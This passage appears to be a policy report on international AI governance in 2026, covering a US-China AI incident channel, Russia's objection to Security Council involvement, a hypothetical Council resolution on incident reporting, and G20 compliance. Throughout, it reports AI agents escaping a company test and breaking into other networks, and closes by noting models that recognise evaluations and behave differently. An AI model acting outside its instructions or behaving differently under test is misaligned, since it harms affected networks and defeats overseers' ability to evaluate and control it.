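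China may also have declined to sign because the declaration called for mandatory testing. Independent evaluation could bring foreign experts into Chinese companies, and testing before deployment would raise the problem of how to handle open-weight models. China may also have wanted to avoid new commitments in the week that Xi was to discuss AI with Trump. None of the other permanent members had signed either, so the missing Chinese signature is only weak evidence that China opposed what the declaration said.

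### The agreement with the United States on AI incidents

American and Chinese economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House announced the results on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

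| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | The two countries have established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | The two countries agree to establish an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel |

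The two versions match closely apart from the Trump administration's name for AI. In these passages, neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, said which officials would run the channel or promised to report every serious case.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and enters the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from American computers and could not easily tell whether the US government had ordered it. If the developer noticed and told the US government, American officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident, identify the model and pass on advice about stopping it. Chinese officials could also call first. In either case, American officials could not provide this information until the developer had reported the escape to them.

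*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline. A hotline lets governments talk but does not necessarily oblige them to. The September announcements are closer to the 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union than to their 1971 agreement, in which they first promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

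A working line helps only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Trump and Xi also addressed this older problem in Washington. Their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, though China's one-page statement gave few details, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. An AI incident could look like a military attack, so officials running the two lines would need to reach each other quickly.

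Wu reports that the two leaders planned to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen in November and later at the G20 in Miami. It is unconfirmed whether officials held the November exchange on AI or whether the incident channel has opened.

The Center on International Cooperation describes the United States and China as responding to the Council "from opposite positions". They could still agree on the channel because it did not require either country to change its view of global governance. The United States accepted a dialogue without a new institution or common safety standards. The agreement set no rules for other countries, so China could continue to call for the UN to lead, as Fu did on 24 November.

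Both leaders had reason to fear that one country might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, so they did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. This shared concern makes the channel plausible, but it would not by itself persuade either government to let the other inspect its companies or delay a model's release.

Open-weight models could limit what the channel between Washington and Beijing achieves. If criminals in a third country used a copy of a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the developer would have no record of their instructions, and the Chinese government might know no more than the American government did. China could describe the model's known weaknesses, but investigators would also need help from the third country, which is outside the channel, to find the attackers and the computers they used.

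## Russia's objection and whether AI belongs in the Security Council

Russia, like China, accepted that the UN should deal with AI, but it told the Security Council to leave the subject to more specialised bodies. Alexander Repkin, a deputy permanent representative, said Western countries might use the Council to press their own interests on everyone else. France, which had called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain and therefore falls within the Council's mandate. Besides holding discussions, the Council can impose general legal duties on every UN member, as it did against terrorist financing in 2001 and the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2004.

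### Repkin's argument

Repkin began by saying that Western states predominate on the Council and want to strengthen their lead in AI. He therefore saw a high risk that they would try to impose a narrow and selfish approach on the whole world. He added that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats for the Council to hear the Global South properly. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported the speech at length in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026).

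The numbers support the complaint about representation. Countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America make up almost three-quarters of the UN's membership, but in September 2026 they held eight of the Council's fifteen seats, including China's. The UN's Western group, with about 15 percent of the members, held five seats, including three of the five permanent ones.

Western members could not have imposed anything alone. Even with Latvia, which sits in the Eastern European group but belongs to the EU and NATO, they had six votes, three short of the nine a resolution needs, and Russia could have vetoed any resolution. The realistic danger for Russia was that repeated Council meetings would give Western ideas about AI more authority without a vote.

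Repkin accused Western states of already bypassing inclusive forums by holding closed summits on the responsible military use of AI without inviting most developing countries. He probably meant the REAIM summits. Russia was not invited to the first, held in The Hague in 2023. His description fits the 2024 summit in Seoul less well, since Kenya and Singapore were among its co-hosts.

He then argued that AI has too many civilian and military uses for a single general debate, so specialists should discuss each one in the body that already works on it. He named one UN forum for AI-assisted cyber-attacks and another for military AI.

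Repkin then turned to the concept note, France's paper setting out the purpose of the meeting. He called it counterproductive to look at AI only as a source of risk and mentioned its reliability, safety and speed. This is a weak reason to keep AI off the Council's agenda, since the Council exists to deal with threats to peace. Discussing a technology's risks doesn't deny its benefits, and two of the people who warned the Council that day ran companies that sell AI.

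Russia had itself warned the Council about AI a year earlier. In September 2025 Dmitry Polyansky, then its first deputy permanent representative, said that a race to expand a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" might cause existential risks, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. Repkin also accepted that AI carries risks, and said that human control was the main way to reduce them. Some of his examples were rules for weapons, such as restricting the types of target a system may attack and limiting how long and over what area it operates. Two others, making systems more reliable and being able to switch them off in time, would also apply to an AI agent escaping from a company's test.

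### The two bodies Russia recommended

For cyber-attacks, Repkin recommended the UN Global Mechanism on information security. This permanent forum, which replaced a temporary working group, is open to all UN members and deals with how states should behave in cyberspace. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chaired its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

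Delegations there described AI as a force multiplier that finds software vulnerabilities automatically, speeds up attacks and helps less skilled attackers, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The forum also has a thematic group on new threats to critical infrastructure. Australia, whose health portal an OpenAI agent had entered the month before, is one of the group's two facilitators.

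This forum could help governments respond to such a case. Its directory of contact points could help an American official find the right person to warn in Canberra. But the UN's existing cyber norms mainly concern the conduct of states. One asks governments not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, which would not cover a government that had not heard about a failed test in a company's laboratory. Some participants also wanted other UN bodies to handle the wider subject of AI's impact and governance. UNIDIR records a request that the forum avoid duplicating talks on it elsewhere in the UN.

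Outside experts may also struggle to take part, because some states have objected to accrediting non-governmental participants. UNIDIR reports a dispute over whether such objections deprive the talks of expertise. Governments would need that expertise for frontier AI, since most information about escaped agents comes from companies and independent evaluators.

For military AI, Repkin pointed to the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording left open whether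 the instrument would be binding.

The group finished its work on 5 September 2026, eighteen days before the Council briefing. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Repkin said the report also contained common understandings of how international law applies to these weapons and how people should control them. He called the report proof that the forum worked and warned the Council against undermining the forum.

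Campaigners were less satisfied. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the text did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The disarmament writer Magnus Løvold called the text heavily watered down.

Governments did not set up either body to deal with loss of control of frontier AI. The Geneva group covers weapons, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not weapons. The Global Mechanism covers the attack, but its remit barely extends to whether OpenAI should have run the test or who should have inspected its safeguards. This seriously weakens Repkin's claim that specialised bodies are already dealing with the subject. It does not affect his complaint about representation, because the Council may be an unfair forum even if no other is suitable.

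Two UN bodies would have suited his argument better. Every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Scientific Panel had just published an account of the July breach. Neither appears in RAPSI's report of the speech. Russia could have argued that the Council should wait for them, although neither can adopt rules.

### What Russia did in Geneva two months later

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to move from the experts' work to negotiations. Repkin had praised this forum as effective. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused until the end to accept the word "negotiate".

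The treaty's members take decisions by consensus, so one government can block any decision. At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

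Russia was not alone in objecting. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. The experts will now report back in 2028.

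Russia's conduct in November shows that it can stop a decision in Geneva as easily as it can in the Council. Every member of the treaty has an equal power to block, which is fairer to Liberia than the Council's rules are, but it means a majority cannot act if any member objects. About a third of the UN's members have not joined the treaty. Russia's conduct does not prove that Repkin's argument was insincere, since a government can prefer a forum and still dislike a proposal made there.

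### France's case for a Council role

The Center on International Cooperation understands France to have argued that the spread of cyber, biological and chemical expertise gives the Council a role. Whether it does depends on what the Council already treats as its business. Since 2004, resolution 1540 has required all states to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If an AI model helps a group with no trained biologists to make a pathogen, only the source of the expertise is new. The Council has already recognised the danger, so France did not need to persuade members that AI in general threatens peace.

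The argument could still apply equally to universities and scientific journals, which also spread expertise with harmful uses and which the Council does not supervise. To single out AI, France would need evidence that a model gives an attacker substantially more help than a library does. Such evidence would justify attention to a few very capable models but would have little bearing on the rest of the industry.

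The argument also fits misuse much better than loss of control, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face though nobody at the company wanted them to. In such cases, France would do better to rely on the risk of confusion between governments. Article 34 of the UN Charter lets the Council investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. An American agent inside an Australian government website fits that description fairly easily, and one inside a Chinese power company certainly would.

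The Council has also treated a danger without an attacker as a threat to peace. In 2014 it applied that term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which threatened to undo the recovery of countries that had recently been at war. This precedent makes a Council role on AI legally possible. But Ebola had by then killed thousands of people, and the AI incidents of 2026 had caused much less damage, so the case for using coercive powers was still weak.

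France's argument is therefore enough to justify a briefing. Repkin's complaint about representation is a stronger objection to a binding rule, because most of the states that would have to obey it would have had no vote on it.

### An objection to the forum and an objection to global governance

Russia and the United States both resisted a larger role for the Council, but for different reasons. Kratsios had warned against a drift towards global governance "in this forum and in others". Repkin said Russia had no objection in principle to multilateral dialogue on AI, including its military uses, if the dialogue was inclusive, worked by consensus and took place between governments.

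Russia backed its objection with a draft resolution on AI governance in the General Assembly. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, passed the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), published on 25 November. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its thirteen points include respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but it does not cover military uses. The full Assembly is to consider it in December.

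Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy representative, said that the countries in favour wanted a digital future without dictates from certain states and corporations. He accused Western governments of trying to stop the text. It passed with 79 votes, but that is only two-fifths of the UN's membership, so Russia cannot fairly claim to speak for the whole Global South.

A change of venue would therefore affect the two objections differently. If a proposal for shared incident reports moved from the Council to the General Assembly, Russia would lose its main complaint, though it might still dislike the proposal's contents. The American complaint would remain. The United States could accept an agreement with its allies to exchange warnings, but Russia would probably call that another exclusive group.

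Repkin said that states decide at the national level what form human control should take, and Kratsios also wanted national governments to handle safety. Neither position leaves much room for a common minimum standard that outsiders could check.

### What the Council can legally do

Besides issuing presidential statements, the Council can adopt a resolution that only recommends action, usually with verbs such as "urges" or "calls upon". It could, for example, urge states to warn one another about escaped AI agents. A government that ignored this advice would not be breaking any law.

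The Council normally imposes a duty under Chapter VII of the Charter, in two steps. It first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as sanctions under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that had no vote on them.

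These decisions bind states. If the Council wanted OpenAI or DeepSeek to report an incident, it would have to tell the American or Chinese government to require such reports, which would then need a law or regulation to do so. A state that failed to require them would breach the Charter, but the Council would need another vote to punish it, and a permanent member could veto any punishment of itself.

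Members have done little to work out when AI would meet the test in Article 39. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists this as one of five gaps in the Council's preparation for AI. Others include its lack of regular access to technical experts and the difficulty of finding out who is responsible for an AI-related attack. That difficulty matters most for escaped agents, because the Council is used to dealing with governments and armed groups that intended what they did, while an escaped agent's developer may have neither intended nor expected the attack.

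### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

For most of its history, the Council used Chapter VII against particular countries or in particular conflicts. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001 after the September 11 attacks, instead obliged every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It had no end date and named no country. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a few governments had ratified and that had not yet entered into force.

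Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004. It bars states from helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass laws against such efforts and keep control of sensitive materials. In both cases the Council set up a committee to which governments report what they have done. The committees can ask questions and arrange help, but they have no inspectors who can enter a country without its consent.

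Lawyers disagreed about whether the Council had the right to do this. Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that it had exceeded its powers in resolution 1373, because the Charter lets it respond to particular situations but not write general laws of unlimited duration. Stefan Talmon accepted in 2005 that the Council can legislate, within limits. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from one event or one country, which favours Talmon's reading. Later practice also favours it, because all fifteen members voted for each resolution and nearly all states have since sent in reports.

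Some governments raised a political objection similar to Repkin's before the vote on resolution 1540. India, which was not on the Council, warned that lawmaking by the Council would upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, an elected member then and again in 2026, doubted that a body dominated by five nuclear powers should write such rules for everyone, but it voted for the resolution.

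Russia voted for both resolutions and co-sponsored the second. The Global South had no larger share of the seats in 2001 or 2004 than in 2026, so under-representation has not always stopped Russia from supporting general duties. Russia might answer that terrorists and proliferators were enemies it shared with the West, while the West leads in AI and Russia does not, but that argument would be more about interests than fairness.

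Resolution 1373 also left terrorism undefined, and some governments used the laws they passed in response against political opponents. Anyone drafting a text on AI would need to define "AI incident", because a government could otherwise demand reports about any chatbot that criticised it.

### A draft resolution on serious AI incidents

Incident reporting is the best subject on which to test the Council's powers, because all four briefers asked for it in some form. No member is known to have proposed the following text, but it could work like this:

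1. The Council determines that serious AI incidents affecting more than one country can threaten international peace and security.
2. It defines such an incident as one in which an AI system acts outside its operator's instructions and enters or disrupts a computer network in another country.
3. It decides that every state must require developers on its territory to report such an incident within 72 hours of discovering it.
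4. It decides that the state must then warn any country affected, and send a short summary to a new Council committee.

In the Australian case, this duty would have required OpenAI to tell the American government within three days of discovering its agent's intrusion, and the American government would have had to warn Australia. The duty would not have helped until the company noticed the intrusion.

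The Hugging Face attack would fall outside this definition if all the computers involved were in the United States, since both companies have their headquarters there. Early in drafting, members would have to decide whether to keep the requirement that an incident cross a border. Removing it would let them catch more early warnings but make it harder to argue that each one concerned international peace.

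The likely votes below are inferences from what governments had said by early December 2026.

| Members | Relevant position | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Denmark, Latvia | Signed the 21 September declaration, which asks governments to share incident reports | For |
| France | Wants rules written within the UN and sees a Council role | For |
| United Kingdom | Made rapid incident reporting one of its principles | For |
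| Greece | Co-organised an informal Council meeting on trustworthy AI in April 2025 | Probably for |
| Liberia | Told the Council not to wait for a collapse, but warned against too much regulation | Probably for |
| Pakistan | Wants cooperation on AI, but questioned Council lawmaking in 2004 | Uncertain |
| Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Panama, Somalia | No text of a September statement found | Unknown |
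| China | Wants the UN to lead and agreed to an incident channel with Washington | For or abstaining |
| Russia | Wants specialised bodies to handle AI | Against or abstaining |
| United States | Rejects global governance in any forum | Against |

Greece's place in the table is based partly on its past actions. Security Council Report lists Greece, France and South Korea as organisers of the April 2025 meeting. According to the Stimson Center, Greece also joined France and Denmark in backing the statement on AI that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025.

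On this count, the draft starts with seven votes and needs two more from Pakistan, China and the four members whose views are unknown. That looks achievable, but the United States would probably veto the draft, because a binding duty supervised by a new committee is very close to what Kratsios told the Council his government would not accept. Russia might also vote against it, or abstain and let the United States take the blame.

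The sponsors could try to avoid the vetoes by weakening the text. If they dropped the committee and let states warn each other directly, the United States would not face a new structure, and the duty would resemble the channel it had just agreed with China. If they asked states to send warnings through the Global Mechanism's directory, the resolution would use Russia's preferred forum. Replacing "decides" with "calls upon" would remove the legal duty but not the veto, which also applies to recommendations. After all these changes, the resolution would do little more than advise governments to use a contact list they already have. It might still be worth adopting, because a government that kept silent about an incident would at least have to explain why.

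Sponsors could also build on resolution 1540, which already requires states to prevent private groups from making biological weapons, whatever tools those groups use. The Council could ask the resolution's committee to study how AI changes that task. This would create no new duty and would answer France's concern about expertise, but it would not cover an AI agent that escapes and attacks a website.

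### What the Council did before and after the briefing

Members have mostly dealt with AI as part of subjects they already discuss. The Center on International Cooperation reports that they held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 about how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts. The Center considers such uses easier to agree on than limits on military AI, which permanent members are developing. The five permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a new Council body devoted to AI.

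The counter-terrorism meeting on 11 September dealt with militants who use AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks, according to Global Issues. It is not confirmed whether members adopted the planned presidential statement that day, or what its final wording was, including the disputed language on technology. A passage on terrorists' use of AI would rest on the Council's long-standing work against terrorism and would not by itself give members a role in supervising AI developers.

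The Council's presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, so Greece held it in October and Latvia in November. On 29 October the Council debated technology and maritime security, including the cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyber-attacks that Global Issues describes as changing the threats to shipping. Global Issues also reports that a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November. The group could give members some of the technical advice they lack, but because it is informal it cannot take decisions for the Council.

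The open debate on 24 November was about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also urged them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with independent oversight, and to hold companies to account as they do in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

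Guterres said governments should build this cooperation through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which serve all countries, and he did not ask the Council to write that framework. He described a narrower "special duty" for the Council, to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace and security. This partly supports Russia's position, since it places general AI governance in more inclusive bodies. But Guterres saw a continuing role for the Council, whereas Repkin had wanted even military AI to be handled in Geneva. Guterres also repeated his call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, three days after Russia had helped to prevent negotiations on one.

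China's ambassador, Fu Cong, went further on loss of control than in his reported September remarks, which had demanded human decisions on weapons. He now said that governments must deal with risks arising within AI systems and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). He also warned that technology leaves governments less time between receiving information and acting on it, and asked them to stay calm and give diplomacy enough room. An AI incident that looked like an attack would test that advice. The published accounts of the debate mention no resolution or presidential statement. So two months after the briefing, the Council had added an expert group and held more discussion, but had adopted no known rule on frontier AI.

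## Whether the G20 can produce safety rules that governments keep

The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need every member's agreement, including that of the United States, China and Russia, which hold vetoes in the Security Council. Judging by the group's record, Britain could get a voluntary standard that most members would at least partly follow. But the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, scored lowest in the latest full assessment of how well members kept their G20 promises.

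### How the G20 reaches a commitment

The G20 has no court and cannot impose a treaty on its members. It also has no charter or permanent secretariat, and its members want to keep it that way, according to the *G20@20 Review Report* (2025) from South Africa's G20 Presidency.

The G20 has no permanent staff, so it relies on the country that holds the presidency, whose officials usually write the first drafts. Groups of officials discuss the drafts, and ministers for subjects such as finance or technology may adopt their own statements. Each leader's appointed negotiator, known as a sherpa, then works with the others to assemble a declaration for the leaders to adopt at the summit. Afterwards, each government decides whether its promise requires a new law, a change in regulations or no action.

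Each new G20 host can drop whatever the previous one started. Britain is fortunate that South Korea takes over in 2028, because the two countries co-hosted the second international AI safety summit in 2024.

In practice, the G20 can issue a declaration without every member's agreement. In 2025 Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and American diplomats told other governments not to sign a joint text. The 19 remaining countries and regional organisations signed a 30-page declaration anyway, according to SAIIA's *South Africa’s G20 Presidency*. Britain could try the same with an AI text in 2027, but the text would then lack the support of the United States, the government with the most power over American developers.

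In September 2026, China accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). A government that objects to one paragraph on AI could likewise accept the rest.

### AI under the American presidency

The United States used its own G20 presidency to argue against international oversight of AI. Before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Canada planned to ask for a balance between innovation and public safety. Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video.

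The G20 ministers adopted two texts on 2 September. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they agreed to apply existing sector rules where they could and to limit new regulation to gaps. They also agreed to consider what people lose when a technology arrives late, which is close to the argument Kratsios made to the Council three weeks later. In the longer statement, they asked each government to write its own rules for new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over them. They wrote that consumers would decide through market competition which AI models best met their needs. Neither text mentions incident reporting or loss of control.

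Britain can still find some support in what the ministers agreed. They encouraged work on the science of measuring AI, which is the AI Security Institute's specialty. They also accepted new rules for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company would be a good example, since most cyber law assumes a human attacker. But American negotiators can answer any British draft by pointing to the sentence on sovereignty. Other governments may also not want to reopen wording they have only just settled. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called consensus in the G20 "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

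As of 5 December, the G20 leaders had not yet met. According to Волков (2026), in *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026*, their summit will take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation. A Russian ambassador said in РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) that negotiators still disagreed about several parts of the draft declaration. It is unconfirmed whether they disagreed about AI.

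AI will be on the agenda in some form. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026), a collection of leaders' articles, lists support for "super intelligence" and digital innovation among the summit's themes. In their articles, Burnham discusses AI and the 2027 agenda, and Xi calls for just and equitable AI governance. It is less clear how much the leaders will negotiate. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had hollowed out the agenda and saw Miami mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

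### An incident-reporting standard, from British draft to national law

Suppose that British officials begin 2027 with the following sentence. It is an invented example, not a known proposal.

*By the end of 2028, each member will require frontier AI developers on its territory to report serious incidents to a national authority within 72 hours, and will warn any country affected.*

Officials could start from the common framework for AI incident reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the type of harm and the system involved. China and Russia are not OECD members, so they might want to change the framework.

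The table shows where the three governments could stop or weaken the sentence. These are inferences from their positions in 2026.

| Stage | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials negotiate a draft | Replaces "require" with "encourage" | Asks for the UN to define an incident | Says that the UN's cyber forum should handle the subject |
| Leaders adopt a declaration | Refuses consensus | Refuses, or accepts only part | Refuses, or asks for a concession on another subject |
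| Governments act at home | Leaves reporting voluntary | Makes reporting compulsory but keeps the reports secret | Does nothing |

The United States could do the most damage. It could remove the word "require" in the spring, which would leave Britain negotiating the details of a voluntary scheme for the rest of the year. It could also accept the word and then do nothing, in which case the most important reports would never arrive. Russia has few leading developers, so its failure to act at home would do other countries little harm, but its refusal could hold up the declaration.

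China would find the domestic step easier than most countries would. Since November 2025 its rules have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, and officials could add escaped AI agents to the incidents covered. The promise to warn other countries would be harder for China to accept, because a warning might reveal a weakness in a Chinese model.

After a year of bargaining, the sentence might read: *Members encourage the voluntary sharing of information on AI incidents, in line with national circumstances.* All three governments could sign this without changing anything they do. It would still have some use if Britain attached a common reporting form, because a company that wanted to warn several governments could fill in one document.

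International bodies can take years to agree on even a standard reporting form. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, reported on how differently countries collected reports of cyber-attacks on banks. It published recommendations in 2023 and a common format in April 2025, which national authorities can choose whether to use. Banks already had regulators that could demand reports. Most AI developers have no such regulator, so Britain's one-year presidency is a short time for similar work on AI.

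Britain would also have to change its own law. In March its AI minister said the national testing body did not need more statutory powers and the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). The summer's incidents had not led to a law for frontier developers by early December.

### How often members keep G20 promises

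The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored how well members keep their promises since the first leaders' summit in 2008. Its analysts choose some commitments from each summit and look for public evidence of what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group converts the average score S into a percentage using 50 × (S + 1).

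This formula makes the results look better than they are. A government that starts work on every promise and finishes none averages 0, which the formula converts to 50 percent, so a result of 70 percent does not mean that members kept seven promises out of ten.

The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) scored members' compliance with 13 of the summit's 174 commitments and found an average of 70 percent. Britain scored 88 percent, China and France 77, Russia 42 and the United States 27, the lowest of any member. The United States kept two of the 13 commitments, partly kept three and failed to keep eight.

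The Biden administration accepted the Rio declaration two months before Trump took office, which probably explains many of the failures. Britain's proposed standards would face the same risk if they were agreed in 2027, because a new American president elected in 2028 could drop a political promise without asking Congress or breaking international law.

*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports a similar record over a longer period, with average compliance of 71 percent across 447 assessments from 2008 to 2024. Compliance averaged 75 percent for promises on digital subjects and 60 percent for those on crime and corruption. Analysts assessed about an eighth of the 3,656 commitments leaders made in that period, favoring those that a government could measurably begin to carry out within a year. The scores also do not measure whether a government acted because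 of the G20, and Britain might have passed the same law without a summit.

A perfect compliance score can mean little, as the G20's one scored promise on governing AI shows. At New Delhi in 2023, leaders agreed to promote international cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave every member 100 percent, including the United States, China and Russia, but governments could comply by joining talks. The evidence for Argentina's compliance included a seminar on web accessibility with a panel on AI.

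A precise promise would probably get a lower compliance score than a vague one but achieve more. On subjects such as health and reform of the international financial institutions, however, Kirton found that compliance was higher when leaders made more, and more specific, commitments. This is only a correlation, and governments may be specific about things they already intend to do. But it still gives Britain a reason to defend "72 hours" in a draft rather than accept "rapid".

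### What became of the Bletchley and Seoul promises

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. According to the UK government's account of the summit, participants recognised that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing risks. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting.

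Governments kept most of those promises. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how around a hundred experts led by Bengio produced an international scientific report, with an advisory panel that included British, American and Chinese representatives. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. But governments did not agree limits on the companies. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the appetite for significant regulation appeared to have waned, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month and shifted its focus towards crime and national security.

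The companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to publish safety policies before the Paris summit. Each promised to state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published policies by the deadline, but Mistral and Zhipu did not. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the companies had not agreed on how soon they had to publish or who would judge them.

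Each company also chose its own limits, so OpenAI could have followed its policy and still run the test from which its agents escaped in July 2026. The Seoul commitments made companies write down how they manage danger, which lets outsiders criticise them, but did not make any company stop dangerous work.

### How voluntary standards become law

California turned part of the Seoul practice into law. Since January 2026, the state has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Legislators could require published frameworks with some confidence because most of the big companies had already written them.

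The law also defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so it would not clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. A G20 standard that copied this definition would miss many of the early warnings that Britain wants.

In November 2010 the G20's leaders endorsed Basel III, a set of banking standards written by central bankers and bank supervisors. It raised the minimum common equity (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) that a bank must hold from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent. Basel III has no legal force of its own, but by the end of 2013 the European Union had passed a law to apply most of it, and American regulators had issued their own rules.

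Basel III gave supervisors a number to check, and they already had the legal power to inspect banks. Governments had also just spent enormous sums rescuing banks. Events in AI this summer were frightening but did not amount to a comparable disaster, and there is no accepted measure of how controllable a model is. An incident-reporting standard comes closest to giving regulators something similar, since they can at least check whether a report arrived within 72 hours.

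The G20 has done worse on its fossil fuel promise. In 2009 its leaders agreed to phase out "inefficient" subsidies, but they did not agree on a definition of "inefficient" or set a firm date. Sixteen years later, the leaders' communiqué did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, an omission that T20 South Africa's *G20* criticizes. If Britain accepts the term "serious incident" without defining it, members will be able to classify their own incidents as minor.

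### What outsiders can check about a model or a training run

A standard also needs verification, and today outsiders can check much more about a finished model than about how a company made it.

The AI Security Institute had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 so that it could look for vulnerabilities before organisations used the models in critical infrastructure, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Such tests can prove that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because it might succeed with another prompt or better tools. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

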